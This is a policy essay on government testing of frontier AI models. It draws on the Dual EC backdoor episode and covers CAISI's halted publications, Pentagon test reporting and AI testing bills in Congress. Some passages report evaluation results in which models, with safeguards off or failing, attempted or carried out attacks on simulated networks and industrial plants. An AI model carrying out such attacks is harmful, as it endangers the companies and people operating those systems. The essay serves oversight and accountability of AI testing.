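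Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not know the secret number e for the NSA's points, so they replaced Q with a point they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state. They said they were not accusing NIST of putting in a back door and did not know whether the designer had the secret number.

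### What NIST knew before it published

NIST had reason to worry well before 2007. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, asked a colleague from industry where Q came from. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints the reply, which said that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. The colleague added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in another way and that he was not allowed to discuss the alternative publicly. The private key would be the secret that opens the trapdoor, but Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered.

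One of Kelsey's drafts helps explain this. In a passage on the security of such generators, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from colleagues, including "one of the NSA guys".

In 2005 NIST and the NSA were developing a parallel standard through an industry committee, and some committee members raised the possibility of a trapdoor. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted to keep them so that existing devices could pass government certification. NIST agreed to keep them. It let users generate their own points but advised against doing so, and it certified only products that included the NSA's points.

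NIST later told outside reviewers that it had not made more changes because the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm and a back door seemed unlikely. The reviewers' findings are in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The department's existing equipment thus helped keep a doubtful algorithm in a civilian standard. Bart Preneel, one of the reviewers, called the argument about existing use very weak. Two devices can communicate without using the same random number generator, so NIST could have allowed other points without disabling anything.

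NIST missed another chance in 2006, when researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that Dual EC's numbers were slightly biased. Discarding more of each output would have removed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical to use. NIST accepted the NSA's claim that this was unnecessary.

### The leaked documents and the question of intent

After the 2007 talk, Schneier told general readers in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. More than fifty certified cryptographic products or components included the algorithm, and it was the default in a widely known software library from the company RSA, although many experts had assumed that nobody would use it.

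In September 2013, *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to the New York Times, a partner in the investigation, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in the Dual EC standard. The agency had privately described getting the standard accepted internationally as "a challenge in finesse". That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

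A research team then tested whether the attack would work on real software for securing web connections. Like Shumow and Ferguson, they first had to replace the standard's points with ones whose secret they knew. Bernstein and colleagues, who took part, report that a small computing cluster took at most about two seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA's library. The hardest attack on Microsoft's software took about three hours.

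These experiments prove that the trapdoor would work for someone with the secret number, but not that the NSA kept or used the number. Nobody had published the number when Bernstein and his colleagues wrote in 2015. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the agency had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow.

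Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, called the agency's continued support for Dual EC "regrettable", according to Threatpost's *NSA Official*. He also wrote that the cost to the Defense Department of switching algorithms was not a good enough reason to keep it. Woit (2015) noted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* that Wertheimer did not say how the NSA had chosen the algorithm's points. Cryptographers replying in Notices of the AMS (2015), a mathematics journal, complained that he had never directly denied that there was a back door.

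A deliberate trapdoor is the most likely explanation. It explains why an open way to make Q was rejected, why there was resistance to fixing the bias, and why RSA was reportedly paid. George's account explains only why the NSA wanted the algorithm in the standard.

The evidence against NIST is much weaker. Its director, Patrick Gallagher, said in 2013 that the agency was not knowingly working to weaken encryption, according to Truthout's *Government Standards Agency Strongly Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard*. Its chief cybersecurity adviser said after the scandal that NIST "still doesn't know" whether the weakness was deliberate, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*.

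### The 2014 review

Gallagher asked the agency's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. They recruited seven experts:

- Vint Cerf of Google
- Edward Felten of Princeton University
- Steve Lipner of Microsoft
- Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium
- Ellen Richey of Visa
- Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute

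Each wrote a separate report, because federal rules on advisory committees did not allow a joint one. They had only a few weeks. NIST needed the NSA's clearance to release their correspondence, and the NSA sent nobody to the main meeting. Preneel said he had too little information to decide whether NIST had been complicit, but Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith.

Felten found that NIST had deferred extensively to the NSA instead of using its own judgement. NIST's few cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the methods they understood best. A NIST employee told the panel that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

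The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems but also directed it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, as NIST explained when it announced the review's results. Lipner pointed out that NIST still had the authority to decide for itself.

A working agreement from 1989, still in force in 2006, gave the NSA more influence over NIST. A joint group, with half its members from each agency, reviewed NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. Either agency could take an unresolved disagreement to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought this procedure might have conflicted with the law if it amounted to a veto. A new agreement in 2010 left out the dispute procedure but kept the joint review.

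NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee recommended more technical staff, more help from academics and industry, and changes to NIST's duty to consult the NSA wherever it hindered NIST's work. Preneel would ideally have abolished the duty.

Rivest wanted at least two cryptographers for every standard NIST had approved or was considering, and suggested starting with a team of about forty. NIST then had "just a handful". The committee itself set no staffing target. Cerf's test was whether NIST could judge the strength of an algorithm without depending on the NSA. The committee's chairman doubted that NIST had the resources to do everything asked of it, and called the task "mission impossible", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from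 NSA* (2014).

### What NIST changed

Within days of the 2013 reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft of a revised standard. NIST then told the committee that it had put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related security work and would hire more specialists (NIST, 2015). The table compares the position when NIST published Dual EC with its plans after the review.

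| Question | NIST's encryption work in 2006 | Plans by early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The president appoints NIST's director, with the Senate's consent, and can remove the director. | No change. |
| Who controls money and staff? | Congress and the Commerce Department. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves. | The same, with $6 million more and additional cryptographers. |
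| Who receives the findings? | The joint group with the NSA saw proposed techniques before the public did. | NIST was reviewing the agreement with the NSA. |
| What access is guaranteed? | NIST had no assured way to learn how the NSA had made P and Q. | No new right, but NSA algorithms would need public analysis before NIST adopted them. |
| Who decides on publication? | NIST, which did not publish all of the NSA's comments or list the agency as an author. | NIST would name NSA co-authors and publish the agency's comments unless the law prevented it. |
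| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic. | Nothing automatic. A new appeals process would cover procedure but not technical content. |

Identifying the NSA's contributions tells outsiders where to look, but it does not give NIST the expertise to assess them. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, wrote that the procedural changes were mostly not enough to prevent another such case. He put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. The formal relationship between the agencies changed slowly. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, a blog post from early 2015, noted that NIST, in its revised draft procedures, reported no changes to its agreement with the NSA.

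### When the NSA's advice helped

None of the seven experts wanted NIST to stop talking to the NSA, and the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s is a good reason for the agencies to keep talking. NIST's predecessor based DES on an algorithm from IBM and consulted the NSA, which suggested changes to the algorithm's S-boxes, which substitute one pattern of bits for another. Nobody explained the changes, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful new method of attack and found that the NSA's changes had strengthened DES against it.

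However, the NSA also pushed for a shorter key. Felten writes that the key was cut from a proposed 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try. Lipner notes that having a shorter key than IBM's earlier 128-bit design made DES easier to build into the hardware of the time. Felten knew of no technical justification for the cut from 64 to 56, and says it hastened the end of DES.

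DES therefore provides equally strong reasons to ask for the NSA's advice and to be able to check it. The agency improved one part of the standard and weakened another, and in the 1970s NIST's predecessor could not easily tell which change was the improvement.

### Borrowed expertise in AI testing

NIST and the NSA now also work together on AI models, through CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce, and the NSA has a leading role in the classified benchmark. If the NSA supplies the tasks, the people who understand them and the secure rooms for running them, being part of a civilian agency does little to protect CAISI's independence. Its staff could sign a joint assessment in good faith and still be in the position Kelsey was in during 2004.

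AI testing is more exposed than encryption standards in one respect, because outside researchers cannot examine a classified benchmark. NIST published the formula for Dual EC, so researchers in Norway and the Netherlands and at Microsoft could find its faults. With a classified benchmark, CAISI's cleared staff may be among the few civilians able to question it. AI testing also has no simple equivalent of choosing Q in public, because publishing the tasks would spoil the test.

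CAISI is better placed in other respects. It can compare the NSA's results with those of its own unclassified tests of hacking ability. A mistaken score is also easier to correct than a trapdoor, which may remain in products for years after the standard changes.

But CAISI has little money to build expertise. Its $10 million a year has to cover every subject it works on, whereas NIST's funding for cryptography and related security work rose by $6 million in 2015 alone. Rivest's figure of forty was for cryptography and doesn't necessarily apply to AI. Cerf's test applies better. By that test, CAISI should be able to repeat an important classified finding with its own cleared staff, on tasks it has chosen, in a laboratory that the NSA does not run.

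The NSA might report that Larch, the invented model that can break into water utilities, scored safely below the threshold. The score could be accurate and still mislead if the benchmark covered military networks and office computers but no water systems. A CAISI employee who knew how water plants work could ask to see the list of tasks and notice the omission. If all the specialists were on loan from the NSA, CAISI would depend on one of them to raise the problem.

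## A duty to publish unclassified findings

Requiring testers to publish a list of what they tried would let more people spot omissions. If the NSA's benchmark left out water systems, for example, a cleared CAISI employee might miss the gap, but anyone who runs a water utility could notice it. American law imposes a similar duty on the Pentagon's operational test director (DOT&E) for weapons tests. CAISI has never had such a duty. It published evaluations because its leaders chose to, and in June 2026 officials told it to stop.

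### The Pentagon's annual weapons report

Section 139 of Title 10, which establishes the director's post, also requires an annual report to Congress on operational and live-fire tests. The director must comment on the money and facilities available for testing and assess any waivers of, or departures from, the agreed test plans. A service that skips part of a test therefore risks Congress finding out.

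The report goes to the defense secretary, the under secretaries, the heads of the services and Congress at the same time. The secretary may comment on it but may not change it. If the director sends Congress a classified report, he must send an unclassified version with it.

Such a report can be informative without helping an enemy. The edition for fiscal 2020, which the Stimson Center cites, counted 871 open deficiencies in the F-35 fighter. That figure showed Congress and taxpayers that the aircraft still needed a great deal of work, but didn't reveal where the faults were.

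An unclassified report can still be kept from the public. Since the early 2020s the office has produced a fuller edition alongside the public one and marked it "controlled unclassified information", a label for unclassified material that agencies may withhold from the public. Members of Congress can read the fuller edition but cannot freely quote it. The statute seems to allow this because the unclassified version it requires is for Congress. For the same reason, it may also have allowed the Pentagon to take the public editions off its website.

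A duty to report also doesn't guarantee that the tests are worth reporting. In 2025 the Stimson Center warned that new Pentagon rules would probably keep Congress from getting the test data it needs. Douglas Schmidt, then the director, had approved a draft of the rules. Under the draft, testers would join a weapon's programme office early in development and assess, one component at a time, the weapon's ability to survive an attack. Some of this analysis could rest on paper studies and computer simulations. Officials would later combine the results into an overall figure. The center thought this figure could mislead even if all the data were accurate, because components that work separately may fail together. The center also objected to a proposal from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, for a new head of all testing, who would stand between the director and both the secretary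 and Congress.

These changes were meant to catch faults early, when they cost less to fix, which is a reasonable aim. The center's warning was also a prediction about drafts, and the staff cuts of May 2025 have probably done more to limit what the director can report. But the warning points to a weakness in any publication rule, because Congress could receive the director's report on time and unaltered and still find less evidence in it.

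### What CAISI published by choice

CAISI's best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release but behind the leading American ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

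No law required these reports, and publishing them is not on NIST's list of the centre's duties. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did tell the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, but only "as appropriate".

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the June executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The instruction reportedly came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre could keep testing models and working with other agencies.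 A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The reported concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold the finding that a model can carry one out, because the companies and people at risk need to know that.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the first objection in Congress. He supported the NSA's part in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, reprints his letter, in which he asks Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to allow publication "to the extent possible". The request was tactful, but it left both men to decide how much could be published.

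### A halt with exceptions

The centre still published some of its work. It completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A joint assessment with the UK institute followed on 23 July, covering another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The centre has also issued guidance on testing methods, most recently in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", made in an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, is therefore too strong.

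But every model assessment that NIST lists from after June is of a Chinese model. The centre has published no assessment of Fable 5, although it tested the model's safeguards.

The reports on Chinese models do include American models for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the UK institute also uses. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

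Six weeks after the halt, the administration thus allowed the centre to publish figures on how well American models can attack computers. It is hard to see why the same kind of figures would be too dangerous to publish in a report about an American model.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was worried about a more selective omission. Khanna (2026) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August about reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Anyone who read only the newest evaluation would not have known that a subject was missing. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September on why officials had blocked the centre from publishing, why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

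In the same letter, Khanna quoted the published finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks, and asked what the department would do in response. He could not have asked such a specific question about an American model.

Ten days earlier, five senators had written to Lutnick and five other senior officials to ask which agencies judge a model's risk, whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a decision. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requests an unclassified reply within thirty days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators also thought a rigorous and predictable process would need a statute.

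### The unpublished framework

On the day of the senators' letter, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order called for. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also secret.

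In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the AI review framework to be published. Some companies had seen it, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had mostly excluded open-source developers. Large companies could prepare for rules that their smaller competitors had not been able to read.

Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany,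 the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that regulating in secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The redactions would hide any corruption, but they are not evidence of it.

The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

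The lawsuit shows why a right to request documents is a poor substitute for a duty to publish them. Protect Democracy had to know that the framework existed, pay lawyers and wait, and by early November it still did not have the main documents. A developer may replace a model in less time than that. The framework should also have been easier to publish than a test result, because rules about who tests a model, for how long, and how a company can appeal need not contain anything useful to a hacker.

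### What a duty would have to specify

Permitting CAISI to publish its findings would change little, because it already had that option before June. H.R. 9363, one of the bills in Congress, would leave publication optional. The two cases suggest what a binding rule would need.

The deadline for publishing findings should depend on an event that the tester's superiors cannot postpone, such as the model's public release. CAISI published a preliminary report on Kimi K3 a week after that model came out, and a full report on GLM-5.2 a month after its release. A summary within a week and a full report within a month look feasible, although reports on American models may need more time to be checked for secrets. The same deadlines should apply when the government decides to block or withdraw a model. In June, that rule would have given the public CAISI's own account of Fable's safeguards.

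**Minimum contents.** The 21-page report on GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026) is a good starting point. It distinguishes the centre's own results from those the developer reported, compares the model with earlier American and Chinese ones, and covers safeguards as well as abilities. A law could also require each report to list the subjects the testers covered, those they left out, and any part of the plan they dropped, as section 139 does for weapons. Readers could then notice a missing chapter on propaganda without comparing the report with an older one.

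The NSA knows best which of its methods need protection, but it also uses the models. The tester could write the unclassified version and give the security agencies a fixed number of days to mark passages they consider secret. An official outside the buying agencies would settle disputes over what stays classified. If the agencies missed their deadline, the report would be published as written.

Each omission from the public version would need a written reason. "National security" would be too vague. A reason such as "The maker has not yet repaired this flaw" can be checked, and it expires once the flaw is repaired. The public version could give the reason in general terms, while the congressional committees would receive the omitted passage.

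The congressional committees should get the full report at the same time as the tester's superiors, and in the same words. Budd and Khanna had to rely on press reports of what CAISI could no longer publish. If the law had required CAISI to send its findings to their committees, they would have known which findings the public wasn't seeing.

A developer lends testers an unreleased model partly because it expects them to keep its methods confidential. It could have a few days to point out trade secrets in a draft report, and could attach a comment, as the defense secretary may with the director's report. The law should state that a model's dangerous abilities are not a trade secret. The developer should have no right to change the conclusions or to hold up the report by disputing it. The five senators also wanted companies to be able to present technical evidence, but they were writing about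 decisions to restrict a model.

The rule would also have to explicitly require public release. Otherwise an agency could comply by issuing a controlled version that only Congress may read.

### A report on Larch

The testers of the invented model Larch could publish this:

> With its safeguards switched off, Larch took control of four of ten simulated water plants. The best earlier model took control of one. Nobody was defending the plants. We did not test gas or rail systems. We have left out the names of the control software and the steps Larch took, because the makers have not yet repaired the flaws. We will review this omission in 60 days.

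An attacker who reads this finding learns that Larch is good at breaking into water plants, but not which product to attack or how. The manager of a water company learns enough to call the supplier. A legislator can ask why the ministry considered four plants acceptable, and a gas company can ask when systems like its own will be tested.

### The objections

Criminals can learn which model to try even from this version. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes wrote that the model's safeguards had not prevented attempts at attacks. They published this a few days before Moonshot was due to make the model available for download. Criminals would soon have found out for themselves, so the warning probably helped defenders more than it helped criminals. If testers find a new way around the safeguards of a model that millions of people already use, publishing it immediately may help criminals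 more. The report should then wait until the developer has repaired the safeguards, but only up to a fixed limit, so that developers don't gain a longer delay by making repairs slowly.

Secrecy about the tasks themselves is easier to defend. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the NSA's role but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects to the lack of accompanying oversight, such as an unclassified summary for Congress or a role for GAO. The government can publish the subjects and scores while keeping the tasks secret.

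A list of untested subjects might help a hostile state find gaps, but it would also help the people who could close them. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, discloses that the simulated network contained a deliberate route for the attacker and that the model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. Without those warnings, readers could have made too much of the one attempt in ten in which Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. Officials may dislike admitting gaps mainly because it is embarrassing, which is not a good reason for secrecy. But a gap might belong in the classified annex if it would take months to close and an attack in that field could kill people.

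The objection that companies might stop cooperating is harder to answer. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without asking anyone, which may be one reason it still publishes on them. But an American developer that expects an unflattering report can stop giving CAISI access to its unreleased models. There is little evidence that developers would do so. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the halt, and developers already publish some of the weaknesses that testers find. Nothing suggests that Anthropic cut off the UK institute's access in response to the institute's report on Mythos 5. But the institute chose to publish that report, and companies might be warier of a tester that is required to publish.

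Secrecy also has commercial costs. The five senators warned that customers who cannot predict when the government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. A favourable public report would also help a developer, particularly a small one without White House connections. The tester could discourage developers from refusing testing by naming those that do. But while access remains voluntary, a strict duty to publish could leave the public with better reports on fewer models. A law that creates the duty should therefore also give the tester a right to access the models.

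## Bills in Congress to establish an AI testing body in law

Only one of the main AI testing bills in Congress would give a government tester the right to see models before release, and it would put the tester in the Energy Department, which builds nuclear weapons. The bills that would write CAISI into law would leave its access to models voluntary. They would make the centre harder to abolish but give it few of the protections that the Pentagon's operational test director (DOT&E) has by law.

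### H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act

The House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill's sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The committee worked from a revised text dated 22 June, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

The bill would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days, presumably by renaming CAISI again. The secretary, acting through an under secretary, would have to appoint a qualified director within three months. That alone would be an improvement, since NIST's own director has been running CAISI as acting director since July. But the bill sets no term of office, and the secretary could dismiss the director without telling Congress why.

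The director would have to consult the defense secretary, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments on all the centre's work, including its tests. None of them would have a veto, but the bill doesn't limit how agencies that buy AI models may use what they learn. Under a similar duty to consult the NSA on encryption, NIST adopted Dual EC, a random number generator it later withdrew amid concerns that the NSA had built in a backdoor.

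H.R. 9363 does better on the choice of models to test. Within 180 days, the centre would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director applies a secret threshold instead. The bill neither repeals nor mentions that order, so the government could have a public definition at the centre and a classified one at the NSA.

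The director could send assessments straight to the science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. This would help if a commerce secretary wanted to suppress a finding. However, the officials receiving the assessments all work for the president, and the defense secretary sits on the council. The White House would also have to include the director whenever it convened agencies to discuss AI policy. Such a rule might have given CAISI's head a place in the discussion in June 2026, when officials decided over the telephone to pull two Anthropic models.

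The director "may" release an evaluation, subject to NIST's usual internal review, but would not have to. This has some value because it leaves the choice to the director, whereas in June White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. A director who published despite such an order would have legal authority to do so, though the secretary could replace them. The committee voted about two weeks after the press reported the halt, but did not make publication compulsory.

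The confidentiality clause may matter more. It would bar the centre from publishing any information from a company without that company's consent. This is reasonable for trade secrets, since developers will not lend unreleased models to a tester that leaks. But it is unclear whether test results from a borrowed model count as the company's information or the centre's. If they belong to the company, the developer of Larch could block a report that Larch breaks into water plants. The centre could still report on Chinese models that anyone can download, so the clause could entrench the one-sided publishing that began in June.

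The same clause bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using a company's information to regulate its related activities. Developers may well show more to a tester whose findings can't be used against them. But if the ban covers test results, the government could not act on the centre's discovery about Larch. Officials would have to establish the danger some other way, perhaps by testing the public version after its release.

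The secretary, rather than the director, would report to Congress each year on the centre's budget, its consultations with other agencies, its staff shortages and any new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The secretary would not have to pass on the results of individual tests. The report would go to the House science and Senate commerce committees, which do not oversee the military or the intelligence agencies.

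### What the Pentagon's test director has and the centre would not

| Question | DOT&E | The centre under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The president, with the Senate's consent to the appointment. The president must give Congress the reasons for a removal. | The commerce secretary, through an under secretary. No Senate vote and no duty to explain a removal. |
| Who controls money and staff? | The Defense Department, within a separate budget line. The secretary must request enough money. | The Commerce Department. The bill authorises $20 million a year. |
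| Who receives the findings? | The defense secretary, the under secretaries and the congressional defence committees, in identical form. | No required recipients. The director may write to the National Security Council and the White House science office. |
| What access is guaranteed? | All records and data in the department that the director considers necessary. | None. Developers may sign voluntary agreements. |
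| Who decides on publication? | The director must give Congress an annual report with an unclassified version. | The director may publish, but needs a company's consent to release its information. |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing automatic, but full-rate production must wait for the report. | Nothing automatic, and no decision has to wait. |
| How is it separate from buyers? | By law, the director is independent of the department's purchasing officials. | It is in a civilian department but must consult the buyers. |
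| When does the law expire? | It has no end date. | Five years after enactment. |

Congress could easily close some of these gaps, though not the one in access. It could require the secretary to explain a director's removal, and it could ask to receive each assessment at the same time as the National Security Council, with the same wording. These changes would give the centre no power over companies, so they should not alarm members who fear regulation.

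The expiry date is harder to judge. AI may look very different in five years, and a forced review would let Congress correct its mistakes. But a centre that needs a new law to survive has a reason not to annoy the committees or the president who would have to renew it.

### Money and staff first

Obernolte proposed two amendments to his own bill in committee to increase the centre's capacity. One would have raised the authorised funding to $100 million a year, because he thought $20 million "insufficient" for so many duties. The other would have removed a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to "undermine future progress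 on the bill".

Their priorities suggest a serious defence of H.R. 9363, which is that stability, money and good staff matter more to a tester than formal independence. A director with perfect legal protection but only a handful of overworked staff could still fail to test Larch on water utilities. In 2025 DOT&E kept all its legal powers but lost most of its staff, and its oversight suffered. The UK institute has no statute, but with several times CAISI's budget it publishes findings that embarrass developers. Votes matter too, because a modest bill that passes would do more for CAISI than a strong one that never leaves committee.

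I would find this defence more convincing if the bill delivered what it promises.

The $20 million is twice what Congress appropriated for 2026 and about a quarter of the UK institute's budget. It is only an authorisation, so Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending acts. The limit of 15 experts is badly drafted. It applies to everyone appointed under a subsection that also covers ordinary staff, so a hostile secretary could read it as a limit on the whole centre.

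The cuts at DOT&E also show that independence and capacity are linked. Hegseth could dismiss the staff because the law left their number to him. A legal minimum staff level, or a requirement to give Congress thirty days' notice of any cut, would protect both the centre's capacity and its independence.

### S. 3952, the Future of AI Innovation Act

Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in February. It too would put the centre in NIST, but mainly to help companies and agencies develop voluntary methods of assessment. NIST's director would set up the centre and carry out its functions, and the bill's section on the centre creates no separate head. The centre would therefore have a Senate-confirmed chief, but one who also has to run the rest of NIST.

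One clause would allow only the centre and the company itself to see material that the company had marked as confidential, which would separate the centre from the buyers more firmly than anything in H.R. 9363. The NSA and the Defense Department could receive combined data that did not identify the company, but not a developer's own documents. The sponsors probably meant to protect trade secrets rather than to keep out military buyers. The clause might also prevent an NSA specialist on loan from helping with a test that relied on such documents.

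The bill would also have NIST and the Energy Department jointly run "testbeds", facilities for testing AI systems. The testbeds would prioritise security weaknesses and dangers such as autonomous hacking and biological weapons, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the programme would end after seven years. Only NIST and the developer could see confidential material from the testbeds, even though the Energy Department would help run them.

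The bill's heading "certifications and audits" refers to temporary fellows, and the bill would not create audits of AI models. The centre's annual report to Congress would cover the contributions of a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups, but would not have to include test findings.

### Private verifiers

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, after which the section on the centre would expire. The centre could also charge large developers fees and keep the money, which would make it less dependent on yearly spending acts but more dependent on the industry it tests.

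The draft would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre but does not place it in NIST. Cybersecurity Dive described it as NIST's centre, while a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office places it "within the Department of Commerce". The secretary could apparently leave it in NIST or move it closer to his own office. Moving it might give the centre more influence, but the centre would lose the distance from politics that a scientific agency provides. The draft would also give the buyers a larger role than H.R. 9363 does, because the director would have to consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in developing the test methods themselves.

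The bipartisan draft's main new feature is the independent verification organisation, a private body that would check how developers manage catastrophic risks. CAISI would license these organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules and review their reports. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

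In July the two sponsors turned the verification plan into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925. The bill does not mention CAISI. Instead, a new under secretary for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license the verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier.

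Unlike CAISI, the verifiers would have a right of access. A developer would have to give them uncensored access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The verifiers would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with a reason for each omission. These rules are strong, and most of them could also work for a government tester.

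The bill would require verifiers to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, and GAO would report on this every year, but the bill does not require independence from government buyers. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon contractor, could probably qualify as a verifier. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, so the under secretary could see any defence money. A rule against verifying a model when one of the verifier's major clients is also a customer for that model would prevent this conflict of interest.

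The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A verifier would have to consider the risk that a criminal would use Larch against a water company, but not the risk that a lawful military operation using it would go badly wrong. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about this kind of military use.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and this would be the only legal way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model for that reason. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and Congress would have to receive a copy and the preliminary reasons within three days. A final order would require written findings, which the secretary would have to publish, with omissions where necessary.

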